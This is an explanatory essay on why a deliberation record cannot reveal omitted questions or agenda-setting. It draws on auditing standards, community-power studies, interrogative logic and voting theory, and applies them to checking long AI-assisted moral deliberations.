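# Omissions and agenda-setting that a deliberation record cannot reveal

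## What a deliberation record shows and what it leaves out

A deliberation record sets out the questions a group asked, the options it compared, the arguments and evidence it weighed, the votes it took and the conclusion it reached. Parliaments, courts and central banks keep such records, partly so that people who were not in the room can check the work. But before any discussion starts, somebody decides what the group will discuss. That choice can greatly change the conclusion even when everything in the record is sound. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied such choices for decades, mostly in committees, legislatures and opinion surveys.

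The subject is newly relevant because some writers expect AI systems to conduct long moral and political deliberations on humanity's behalf. People would then depend on records they had no part in making and could not read in full.

### The long reflection

This expectation grows out of a proposal called the long reflection. In the philosopher Toby Ord's version, quoted at the start of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then takes its time to decide which future it wants. Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. According to *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Ord suggests centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggests perhaps a million.

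In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. He argues that people today are probably making errors just as deep, so it would be rash to commit civilisation to present values. If humanity may last for billions of years, ten thousand years of thought is comparatively short, like the few minutes a person might spend reflecting before choosing a career.

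Critics doubt that the pause could ever begin. According to the EA Forum, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson object that driving existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to settle. If the critics are right, people will have to deliberate about urgent choices while making them, and whoever picks the questions will have to do so in a hurry.

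*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a century of technological progress in a single decade looks likely even on conservative assumptions, since the cognitive labour available from AI models grows more than twentyfold each year. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the same idea to ethics, suggesting that at some point a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* discusses a more modest system that already exists, a language model that researchers designed to help people with opposing views find common ground.

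Supporters disagree about who should make the final decisions. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill wants AI systems to do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people keep the judgement, or at most hand it over gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. The pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go much further and give AI systems most high-stakes decisions, because they could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Bentham's Bulldog would first require the systems to be aligned, good at philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent, highly intelligent and tested on lower-stakes decisions. These conditions don't cover which questions the systems get or who writes them, so a system could meet all six and still answer a badly chosen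 question.

Under either plan, people need a way to check the work, but the record can be too long to read in full. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 33 years to read a record of a billion words. People could check it faster by reading a random sample, reading a summary, or running the deliberation again to see whether it reaches the same result.

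### Briefs, agendas and omissions

A deliberation starts from a brief, the instructions that set its question, its options, its starting premises (claims the deliberators must take as given) and the evidence they may use. The agenda is the questions and options the deliberators take up, and the order in which they do so. The agenda-setter is whoever sets the brief or the agenda, which may be a person, an institution or another AI system.

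Inspection here means any check that compares the record only with itself and with general standards of good reasoning. An inspector can check whether a step follows from the steps it cites, whether the votes add up, or whether the conclusion goes beyond what the arguments support.

An omission is a question, option, premise or piece of evidence that is absent and would have mattered to the conclusion. The definition requires that it would have mattered because every record leaves out nearly everything. For example, a pensions committee's failure to mention astronomy is not an omission, because astronomy has no bearing on its conclusions.

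False entries and deleted entries resemble omissions but are much easier to catch. A false entry, such as a citation of a survey that nobody conducted or a count of nine votes in favour when there were seven, is on the page, so an inspector who finds it can investigate. A deleted entry usually leaves a trace, such as a gap in the numbering or a later step that refers to the missing one. Engineers can make deletions unmistakable by storing with each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that removing an entry breaks the chain of codes. An omission leaves no such trace because the entry was never written, so the numbering is continuous and the chain is intact.

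The record also doesn't show why something is missing. An agenda-setter who leaves out an option to get a certain answer produces the same text as one who never thought of it. For that reason, "steering" here covers any case in which the choice of brief or agenda changes the conclusion, whether or not anyone intends it. Intent still matters for blame and for prediction, since a deliberate steerer will favour gaps that readers are unlikely to notice. But evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as discarded drafts or correspondence.

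### How much a sample can find

Random sampling is a good check on the things it can check. Suppose that 1% of the steps in a very long record are defective, and that a reader recognises a defect on seeing one. Each randomly chosen step is then sound with probability 0.99, and a sample of 300 steps contains at least one defect with probability

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The length of the record hardly affects the chance of catching a defect. If 1% of steps are defective, 300 draws from a record of a million steps cover only 0.03% of it, but the chance of catching at least one defect is still about 95%. Rarer defects require bigger samples. With one defective step in a thousand, 300 draws catch something only 26% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Less alert readers also lower the chance. If the reader notices only half of the defects they see, 300 draws at the 1% rate catch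 something 78% of the time. Paying for more or better readers can raise the probability again in both cases.

A sample draws only from the recorded steps, so it can't include a step that should be in the record but isn't. The probability of drawing that step after *n* draws is 1 − (1 − 0)^*n* = 0, however large *n* is. Someone who spent the 33 years needed to read every word would eliminate sampling uncertainty but be no closer to finding the missing step.

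A summary of the record has the same gaps, and it may also omit things the record contains. Its author could fill some gaps from other sources, but the result would then be more than a summary.

### How auditors look for what is missing

Accounting rules have long addressed this problem. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, separates two sources of error. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample misleads because it leaves out part of the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers all other sources of error, and it remains even if an auditor examines every transaction. The standard gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts listed in a company's books. However many customers reply, their replies cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never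 listed.

Auditors therefore test separately whether what is recorded in the books is real and whether anything is missing. In its guidance for exam candidates, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, calls the first occurrence for transactions and existence for assets and debts, and calls the second completeness. To test whether recorded sales are genuine, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test whether any sales are missing, the auditor starts with customer orders and traces them forward to the ledger. Similarly, an auditor checks that recorded machines exist by picking items from the asset register and going to look at them, and checks whether the register is complete by picking machines on the factory floor and looking them up in it.

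According to the PCAOB, an auditor looking for omitted items should sample from a source that includes them. For example, the auditor can check for unrecorded purchases by looking at payments the company made after the accounting period closed, and for unrecorded sales by starting from the shipping documents.

Reading a random sample of a deliberation record is an existence test. It can usefully establish that the arguments are valid and the cited evidence is real. To test completeness, an inspector would need a separate source to compare the record with, as an auditor compares a company's accounts with shipping documents. A hidden purchase usually leaves traces with other people, such as the supplier's invoice and the bank's record of the payment, but an option that a panel never considers leaves none. No complete list exists of the questions a moral deliberation ought to have asked, so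 anyone who wants a second source has to create one, for instance by commissioning a separate brief or by estimating how many items are missing.

### What a rerun repeats

Rerunning a deliberation seems like a more independent test, and it does catch some problems. A second run will probably not repeat a chance mistake, and the second panel may find an option that the first happened to overlook but its brief allowed. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning.

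Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run starts from the same brief. Suppose a panel has to recommend a carbon tax, and its brief leaves out a whole category of damage. Its answers centre on £50 a tonne, with a standard deviation of £20 between runs, whereas a complete brief would have centred them on £120. Averaging a hundred independent runs reduces the standard error to £2 but leaves the £70 gap unchanged, so the wrong answer looks more reliable than it did after one run.

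Gaps of this kind can arise without bad faith. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how to build an AI that reflects well on morality, and observes that even a system skilled at reflection needs reasonable starting points. One way to provide them is to point the system towards the things humans value, much as people do with children. He sees some risk that the pointers will miss important components. If they do, rerunning the reflection from the same pointers will start with the same components missing.

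He also suggests a partial remedy: supplying a great deal of human writing and talk about what people value. AI systems with wide knowledge will sometimes fill gaps in a brief by themselves, and the missing item then appears in the record. But a brief that lists the options to compare and the evidence to admit can exclude something every panel member knows about, and will exclude it again on the next run. Even when the brief allows the item, several copies of one model may all overlook it because they learned from the same material.

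### A strong claim and a weak one

How much follows depends on how strongly one states the claim. The strong version is that no reading of a record can ever reveal an omission, while the weak version is only that no check that refers solely to the record can reveal one.

A deliberation record can reveal an omission to a reader who already knows about what was left out. Suppose a hospital committee compares two drugs for a condition and, after careful reasoning, recommends the first. A pharmacist reading the minutes notices that the committee never considered a third drug, which is cheaper and works better. She can spot the omission because she is comparing the minutes with what she already knew about the third drug.

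The same example supports the weak version. Suppose that in one world the third drug exists and a hospital's brief leaves it out, while in another world nobody has ever developed it. The hospital committees in both worlds compare the same two drugs on the same evidence, and their minutes match word for word. An inspector who has only the minutes and the general rules of good reasoning must therefore reach the same verdict on both, and could not identify the record with the omission even with more patience or intelligence.

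An item missing from one part of a record is sometimes present in another. ACCA describes auditors who read through a company's repairs account and find purchases that belonged in the asset register. Similarly, a deliberation record may mention an option in an early piece of evidence and never compare it with the others, and an inspector can catch that from the record alone. The weak version applies only to what is absent from the whole record.

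A checklist rule such as "always compare the options with doing nothing" is useful because it flags any record that skips the comparison. But it flags both hospitals or neither. It can show that a standard item is missing, and someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether anything belonged there. If the item is filled in but lacks the best candidate, the record still passes the checklist.

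The practical hope is that readers like the pharmacist will catch omissions, preferably many readers who are unlike one another. The essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* credits much of society's moral progress to a spread-out network of people with different blind spots, who can point out each other's errors. Such readers are the reason for publishing records at all, but they are a real but unreliable safeguard. Someone who knows what is missing has to happen to read the relevant part and notice the gap, and people notice gaps less readily than one might expect. The safeguard is probably weakest for deliberations that go beyond what any human expert knows, which are the ones people most want AI systems for.

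### The star-settlement panel

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, as quoted by MichaelA, gives the attempt to spread to the stars as its example of an irreversible decision that might warrant a long reflection first. In *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) fears that whoever reaches space first could permanently copy their moral errors across the universe, and wants AI philosophers to spend a long time on ethics before that happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System.

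Suppose an international assembly has to decide whether to give its consent and asks a panel of AI systems for advice. A secretariat writes the brief, which asks how soon humanity should settle other star systems. The panel works for six weeks, produces a record of two million steps, and concludes that humanity should do so within fifty years.

The assembly appoints inspectors, who draw 300 steps at random and find no defects. If 1% of the steps were defective, this would happen only about one time in twenty. They trace the evidence cited in those steps to its sources, and the sources are real. The chain of codes is unbroken, so nobody has deleted anything. A summary by a different AI system matches the text. Twenty reruns from the same brief all arrive at a date within fifty years. The inspectors certify the record, and they are right to do so on every point they tested, but a different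 brief on the same problem would have led the same panel to another answer.

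## Keeping questions off the agenda

The secretariat in the star-settlement case asked how soon humanity should settle other systems, but never whether it should or who has the right to decide. Political scientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to find out who held power in American cities. Some studied the decisions city governments had made. Others replied that the most effective use of power might be to stop a decision from coming up, and the two camps argued for more than a decade about whether anyone could prove this had happened.

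### Counting winners in New Haven

The argument started with Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Earlier researchers had often asked well-placed residents who the powerful people were, which measures reputation. Dahl wanted firmer evidence, so he picked important decisions, worked out what each side had wanted, and looked at who got their way. He counted people as influential if they pushed a policy through against opposition, vetoed someone else's policy, or started a policy that nobody opposed. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

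Dahl, in effect, read the city's record and counted who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method detects only the power people use in open disputes. People can also exercise power by reinforcing the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public life. Bachrach and Baratz noted that when this is most successful, nobody can connect it with a decision on any specific issue.

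Their best example came from Dahl's own book. The Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent citizens, reviewed the urban renewal plans of New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee. It never initiated or vetoed a proposal, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. But Dahl also remarked that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. If Lee only sent it plans he knew it would like, it could equally have been too powerful for him to oppose, and its minutes would look the same in either case.

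Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered with evidence from outside the minutes. He had watched Lee and his lieutenants at work, and he reported that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation in the city for doing the mayor's bidding. By one measure, New Haven's renewal programme in 1966 came to $790 per resident, against an average of $54 for all cities. A programme that large makes it hard to believe the mayor was timid. It is weaker evidence about proposals Lee never made, because businesspeople can welcome a huge renewal programme and still be the reason a mayor avoids raising taxes. Dahl wrote that the city's economic elite cared mainly about keeping taxes down, and that mayors appointed businessmen to the Board of Finance to reassure them, but *Who Governs?* did not examine that board's decisions.

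### Non-decisions and the mobilization of bias

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined non-decision-making as the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A non-decision is the suppression of an issue before it comes up for decision. This differs from deciding to do nothing, since a council that votes down or postpones a smoke ordinance has made a decision that appears in the minutes.

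Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz borrowed the term "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who used it for the way an organisation's rules and values favour some issues over others. For example, if a town settles everything by unanimous vote, one objector can block any change, so the rule favours whatever the town already does, even if nobody chose the rule for that reason.

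Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied a rural American community that they called Springdale. They found that its school administrators had serious grievances but never raised them, because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it decided issues unanimously, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz point out that nobody had ruled against the administrators, and that the town's leaders may have upheld the bias without being aware of it.

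The last point was also their answer to one of Dahl's arguments. Dahl had interviewed fifty prominent New Haven citizens, and none hinted at a secret cabal. But people whose position nobody has seriously challenged may dominate a city without knowing it.

### How an issue disappears

In Springdale the administrators kept quiet because they expected to lose. When people leave an issue out for this reason, the minutes don't record it, and only the people who kept quiet have the evidence. People who keep quiet are not necessarily weak. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle that identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of the leading figures favoured a proposed right-to-work law but were afraid to support it publicly, and the measure failed.

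An agenda-setter can also rule an issue out of scope, and whether the record shows this depends on when it happens. If a member raises the issue in a meeting and the chair refuses to hear it, the minutes will normally show the refusal and perhaps the reason. But nobody has to refuse the issue if whoever drafts the brief leaves it outside the terms. The terms remain on record, but a reader will probably take them as a description of the job rather than as a decision to exclude the issue.

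Referring an issue to another body leaves a much better trace, because the entry names that body. A reader can then find out whether it ever took the issue up, but someone checking one committee's record seldom has the other's too. Suppose a housing committee refers rents to the finance committee, which considers them a housing matter. Neither committee discusses rents, yet both sets of minutes are in order. Most referrals are sensible, so the entry alone does not show that a committee was avoiding the question.

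Redefinition is probably the hardest to catch, because a reader looking for the topic will find it. Suppose residents complain that a factory is making their children ill, and an official files the complaint under "emissions monitoring". The council then spends a year comparing sensors, and the record thoroughly covers the wrong question. A reader can compare the complaint with the official's version if the original letter is still in the file, but not if the official rephrased it before opening the file. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems in schools, hospitals and welfare agencies can redefine questions routinely, by turning need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone decides a particular case.

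### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study non-decisions systematically. It compares Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted air-pollution controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

Crenson looked for differences that could explain the thirteen-year gap. One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and a strong party organisation ran the city's politics. East Chicago's industry was split among several companies, and its party organisation was weak when the controls passed. U.S. Steel didn't need to campaign against controls, because people in Gary expected it to object and for years did not press the issue. When activists approached its executives, the executives were sympathetic but committed to nothing, which gave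 the activists nothing to fight. Crenson then analysed 51 American cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

A reader of Gary's council minutes from the 1950s could not tell whether the city's air was polluted. Comparing Gary with East Chicago gives the reader a reason to expect an entry about air pollution that is missing from the minutes, much as a shipping document gives an auditor a reason to expect a recorded sale.

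But comparing two cities can't separate the effect of a dominant company from that of a strong party. The study of 51 cities helps, although Debnam complained in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that it reduces communities to statistical artefacts. A more serious worry is that Gary's residents may have put up with smoke because they wanted the jobs. The political theorist Steven Lukes, who admired Crenson's work, thought it obvious that informed people would rather not be poisoned, but only assuming that cleaner air would not take away their jobs. That is a large assumption in a one-company town. The comparison makes it likely that the company's position kept pollution off the agenda, but it is less clear what the residents would have chosen if asked.

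### Grievances that nobody forms

The Springdale administrators at least knew what they wanted. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974, adds a third dimension to the two that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz had described. Powerful people may, even without meaning to, shape what others notice, believe and want, so that those others never form a grievance. There is then no grievance to find in the minutes or in private conversations.

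Dahl conceded in 1958 that an elite might have so much influence over ideas that a kind of false consensus would exist. He still thought researchers could confirm this only by looking at who won key decisions, which is odd, since a false consensus would prevent those decisions from arising.

Genuine and manufactured contentment look the same, which makes the third dimension hard to identify. To tell them apart, an observer has to claim to know what people would want if nobody had influenced them, and it is easy to base that claim on one's own politics. People also limit their wishes to what seems feasible, sometimes without anyone pushing them to.

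The political scientist James Scott doubted that such deep acceptance is common. He studied slavery, serfdom and untouchability, and argued that subordinate people mostly pretend to consent in public and voice their dissent among themselves. If he is right, many people who seem to have no grievances are keeping quiet because they expect to lose, and the evidence is in what they say out of their masters' hearing. The slaves in Aristotle's Athens presumably objected to slavery, but hardly anyone wrote down what they thought.

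### The case against non-decisions

Wolfinger thought the whole idea was useless for research. He argued that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and demands data that researchers can hardly ever get. Even the data they can get, he added, don't support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also observed that nobody, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on it. (Crenson's book came out the same year.)

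Another problem is that the number of things a city doesn't decide is unlimited. New Haven's council never debated a municipal opera house or a ban on bicycles, for example, and a researcher who can choose freely among such omissions could attribute any of them to a hidden elite.

In a 1970 book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz broadened the concept, redefining a non-decision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Their examples included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration, which they counted because it weakened the leverage of militant black residents. Wolfinger remarked that, on this definition, a decision-maker seems to commit a non-decision every time he wins. This criticism seems right. If conservative appointments and liberal majorities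 both count, it is hard to imagine what wouldn't, and the 1963 definition is much better.

Debnam had a different objection, that the concept fails to distinguish covert control from general bias. Someone who quietly gets a topic dropped controls the outcome, but nobody in particular exercises control through a unanimity rule, which may well block changes that the town's leading citizens want. He also thought the concept requires an exact boundary between political and non-political matters, since the suppression is supposed to happen at that boundary, and that nobody can draw it.

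Confusing control with bias matters less when checking a deliberation than when studying who rules a city, because either can change the conclusion and so both count as steering. The distinction does matter when fixing the problem, since dismissing a secretary who keeps awkward questions off the agenda won't change a rule that excludes them automatically.

### Looking for suppressed issues

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that nobody can observe a non-event. They granted that a non-decision is invisible, but replied that a researcher can observe both a latent issue and the bias that holds it back. This also solves much of the counting problem. Nobody in New Haven had a grievance about union with Canada, for example, so its absence from the agenda needs no explanation.

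The hard part is finding the grievances that were kept off the agenda. In their Baltimore book, Bachrach and Baratz warned that questioning people directly would achieve little, because those involved might be unaware of what had happened, eager to hide it or preoccupied with defeat. Wolfinger points out that they made almost no use of their own survey of Baltimore residents.

People may stay silent about a real grievance even when nobody stands in their way. The economist Mancur Olson argued that people often stay out of collective action because one person's effort is unlikely to change the result. So a researcher also has to show that people kept quiet because of the bias. The Springdale case shows this, since the administrators knew what opposition they faced. But Wolfinger notes that when residents there mobilised enough support for a measure, the village board gave way because it feared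 a rival slate of candidates, so the board was also anticipating reactions.

Comparing similar places is stronger in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what anyone is willing to admit. But the places must be well matched, and even Gary and East Chicago differed in more than one way. A researcher can also wait for a submerged issue to surface, as Black Americans' demands did in the South. Bachrach and Baratz expected the issue's opponents to then use openly and deliberately the bias that had previously worked by itself. That makes the bias much easier to see, but only after the issue has surfaced.

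These replies support a modest version of the idea. A researcher can show that a particular issue was missing for a reason, by finding people who wanted to raise it and learning why they didn't, or by finding a similar place where it came up. Nobody can show that a city has no suppressed issues. The useful evidence comes from interviews, neighbouring cities and later events, and hardly ever from the minutes.

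### Questions as filters

Logicians have since described more exactly how questions limit conclusions, whether or not anyone is exercising power. In *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, Baltag, Boddy and Smets treat a person's set of questions, which they call an interrogative agenda, as a filter on what that person can learn.

Start with all the ways the world might be. A question sorts these possibilities into groups, one for each answer, and possibilities that differ only in ways nobody asked about land in the same group. Now suppose someone announces a fact *P*, which is true in some possibilities and false in others. In this model, a listener *a* absorbs only

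*P*ₐ = {*s* : *s* ≈ₐ *s*′ for some *s*′ in *P*},

where *s* ≈ₐ *s*′ means that all of *a*'s questions have the same answers in *s* and *s*′. In plain terms, listeners keep whatever the announcement implies about their own questions and discard the rest.

In their example, a hiring committee compares John and Mary. John scores 10 for references, 10 for philosophy and 0 for logic. Mary scores 6, 8 and 10, so she wins by 24 points to 20. Alan knows the scores for references and philosophy and thinks only those matter. Betty knows the scores for references and logic and thinks only those matter.

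Betty tells Alan the logic scores. They are compatible with every combination of scores for references and philosophy, so *P*ₐ includes every possibility and Alan learns nothing. He learns nothing even if she announces that Mary has the higher total. Mary can gain at most ten points on logic, so the announcement implies only that John leads by fewer than ten on references and philosophy combined, and Alan already knew that John leads by six. After both members have shared everything, the references are the only scores that both accept, and John may get the job.

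In *Questions as cognitive filters*, Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2025) argue that even when both members know every score, the winner still depends on which questions they count. They simplify the scores to ones and zeros. John gets 1 for references, 1 for philosophy and 0 for logic, and Mary gets 0, 1 and 1. Under the rule they call total dominance, a candidate wins by doing at least as well as the other on every question that counts and better on at least one. The table compares the result of this rule with the result of adding up the original scores.

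| Questions that count | John's total | Mary's total | Winner on totals | Winner by total dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 10 | 6 | John | John |
| References and philosophy | 20 | 14 | John | John |
| References and logic | 10 | 16 | Mary | No decision |
| Philosophy and logic | 10 | 18 | Mary | Mary |
| All three | 20 | 24 | Mary | No decision |

Under total dominance, including every question that anyone cares about produces deadlock, unless each member's own list already pointed to the same winner. A divided committee therefore has to drop some questions to reach any decision, and its choice of which to drop determines who gets the job. Conradie and colleagues consider a procedure in which each member strikes one question from the other's list and the committee pools what is left. Of the four possible results, two favour John, one favours Mary and one is a deadlock. Adding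 up scores avoids the deadlock, but then somebody has to decide how much weight to give each question.

Baltag and colleagues regard the choice of John as a failure because they assume all three scores matter. Conradie and colleagues decline to call either outcome good or bad. Their attitude fits better where people disagree about which considerations matter, as in much moral disagreement, because an inspector then has no agreed full list of considerations to hold the committee to.

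Filters of this kind often exist for ordinary reasons. *Outlier detection using flexible categorisation and interrogative agendas* (2023) gives the example of a retailer's sales data, where someone looking for fraud and someone choosing staff to reward would pick out very different transactions as unusual. Geographers noticed for centuries that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Nobody had to suppress this observation because, as Baltag and colleagues recount, it answered no scientific question of the day, and scientists put it down to coincidence.

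Geologists eventually changed their questions, whereas the model assumes that people keep theirs fixed. That assumption is too pessimistic about most committees, but it is fairly accurate for a panel that has to stick to its brief.

### How soon, whether and who

The answer to the secretariat's question, "How soon should humanity settle other star systems?", is a date. The answer would be "within fifty years" if humanity ought to settle the stars by then. It would be the same if humanity ought not to settle them at all, but fifty years was the least bad deadline if it insisted on going. The panel can reason flawlessly for six weeks, and repeat the exercise twenty times, without finding out which of these is true.

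Objections to settlement can still get into the record, but as reasons for a different date. The fear that early settlers will copy their moral errors across the universe becomes an argument for waiting another decade. The worry that no living person can consent on behalf of a settler's great-grandchildren becomes a "governance risk" that justifies a delay. A good panel might protest that the question assumes too much, and inspectors should look for such a protest, but a panel instructed to recommend a date may not make one.

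The question of who may decide is missing altogether. The assembly takes it for granted that its own consent is the one that counts.

The record doesn't show why these questions were left out. Several small states may have wanted to ask "whether", expected to lose and said nothing. The secretariat may have thought the assembly had settled the matter years ago. The question of authority may be on the list of a legal committee that has never met. To find out, the inspectors would have to read the secretariat's drafts and letters, talk to the delegations that kept quiet, and see what other bodies asked before making similarly irreversible choices. They could also commission an independent brief. But if every delegate grew up believing that humanity belongs among the stars, the inspectors will find nothing in the letters and interviews, and an independent author with the same upbringing may well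 also ask "how soon" instead of "whether".

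## Choosing the options and their order

Even when a group has taken up the right question, somebody has to list the possible answers and decide the order in which to compare them. Economists and political scientists have used proofs, experiments and real elections to study how much influence this gives that person. They have found anything from almost complete control to very little influence, depending mainly on whether the members agree, whether they look ahead and whether anyone else can add an option.

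### Three voters, three winners

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to choose between options A, B and C. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B (Ann and Cara), B to C (Ann and Ben), and C to A (Ben and Cara). Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, which political scientists call a majority cycle.

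Committees often vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. There are three ways to do that here.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Vote that never takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 2–1 | C beats A, 2–1 | C | B against C, which B would win |
| B beats C, 2–1 | A beats B, 2–1 | A | C against A, which C would win |
| C beats A, 2–1 | B beats C, 2–1 | B | A against B, which A would win |

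Whichever option enters last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can have any result she likes while counting every vote correctly.

Each order also leaves out one comparison, the one the winner would lose. Someone who reads in the minutes that A beat B and then C beat A will naturally take C for the group's favourite. The votes alone don't show that B would have beaten C, but a reader could work this out if the secretary also recorded everyone's full ranking.

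### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that the problem can be far worse when a policy has several features that each vary by degrees, such as a budget divided between schools, roads and police. Some sequence of majority votes then leads from any policy to any other. The theorem assumes that each member judges policies by their distance from an ideal policy, that the group votes between the current policy and one proposal at a time, and that every policy would lose a majority vote to some alternative. This last assumption nearly always holds with two or more features, because exceptions require the members' ideal policies to form a very symmetrical pattern.

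Suppose three households are choosing a site for a clinic, and each wants it as near home as possible. One lives at a crossroads, one 6 km east of it and one 6 km north of it. The current plan puts the clinic 2 km east and 2 km north of the crossroads, less than 4.5 km from everyone. A planner then proposes five changes, one at a time.

| Vote | Proposed site, measured from the crossroads | Households in favour |
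|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 km east, 3.9 km north | East and north |
| 2 | 3.8 km west, 3.9 km north | Crossroads and north |
| 3 | 2.0 km east, 9.7 km north | East and north |
| 4 | 2.0 km east, 9.6 km south | Crossroads and east |
| 5 | 15.5 km east, 3.9 km north | East and north |

Each proposal moves the clinic slightly nearer to two households and much farther from the third. After five 2–1 votes, the clinic is more than 10 km from everybody, and all three households would rather have kept the original site. To find each new site, the planner reflects the current site across the line through two of the homes, then moves the reflected point slightly closer to the line. The reflected point is exactly as far from each of those homes as the current site is, so moving it closer wins both households' votes.

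*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the assumption about distance. The result requires only that members' preferences be continuous and that no two members have identical preferences over any region, however small. An agenda can then reach virtually any policy, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative, as with the clinic.

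The theorem proves only that a path exists. To follow it, a real chair would need to know everyone's preferences in detail, and the members would have to vote for whatever they prefer at each step without considering where the votes will lead. She would also need the power to end the voting, since anyone who could propose the original site again after the fifth vote would win unanimously. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, find that in general it is much easier to move a group towards the middle of its members' ideal points than away from it. Plausible agendas will therefore probably end near the middle.

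If all three households lived along one straight road, the planner could do nothing. The middle household's home would beat every other site on the road, whatever the order of the votes. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), therefore considered letting a group vote on one dimension at a time. If the households first settle how far east the clinic should be, and then how far north, the middle position is zero both times and the clinic goes to the crossroads. This result is stable, but it depends on the choice of dimensions. If they vote first along the line from south-west to north-east, and then along the line from north-west to south-east, the same households put the clinic 3 km east and 3 km north. (Splitting one proposition into several yes-or-no questions raises further problems.)

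### Take it or leave it

An agenda-setter who controls the only proposal can influence the outcome even without a voting cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and proposes one that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the budget goes to a fallback level already set by law.

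The result is easiest to derive if each voter has an ideal budget and dislikes an overshoot exactly as much as an equal shortfall. Call the median voter's ideal *m* and the fallback *q*, and suppose *q* is below *m*. A voter prefers a larger proposal *p* to the fallback if their ideal is above the midpoint between the two, (*p* + *q*)/2. If voters who are indifferent say yes, the proposal passes as long as this midpoint is no higher than *m*:

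(*p* + *q*)/2 ≤ *m*, so *p* ≤ 2*m* − *q*.

Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 50. If the fallback is 20, the official can get 2 × 50 − 20 = 80. If the fallback is 0, she can get 100. The worse fallback lets her get another 20, even though the voters want the same thing in both cases. If someone else could put a budget of 50 on the ballot, it would beat the fallback and either of her proposals.

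Romer and Rosenthal prove a version of this without the symmetry. As long as the fallback is below the median ideal, and the fallback and the proposal share the same tax structure, lowering the fallback never reduces the budget the official can get. If the fallback is at or above the median ideal, no larger budget would pass. They also show that an official who sincerely wants a large but limited budget behaves the same way until she reaches her ideal, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

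The model has some odd consequences. Voters may be better off if officials can raise some taxes without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no service. Romer and Rosenthal also warn that zero-base budgeting, which makes an agency justify its whole budget from zero, could strengthen the agency if legislators can't bear to lose the service. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve one that they all consider too expensive.

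The minutes of the budget vote would correctly record that at least half the voters accepted 100 rather than nothing. A careful inspector could notice from them that the official made only one proposal and that the fallback was very bad, but could not tell from either fact that the voters wanted 50.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon's school districts as a test. A district there could spend up to a certain amount without a vote and needed its voters' approval for anything more. The law based this amount on the district's spending in 1916 and let it grow by 6% a year. By the 1970s, this fallback was comfortable in some districts and little or nothing in many others, for reasons unrelated to their current superintendents.

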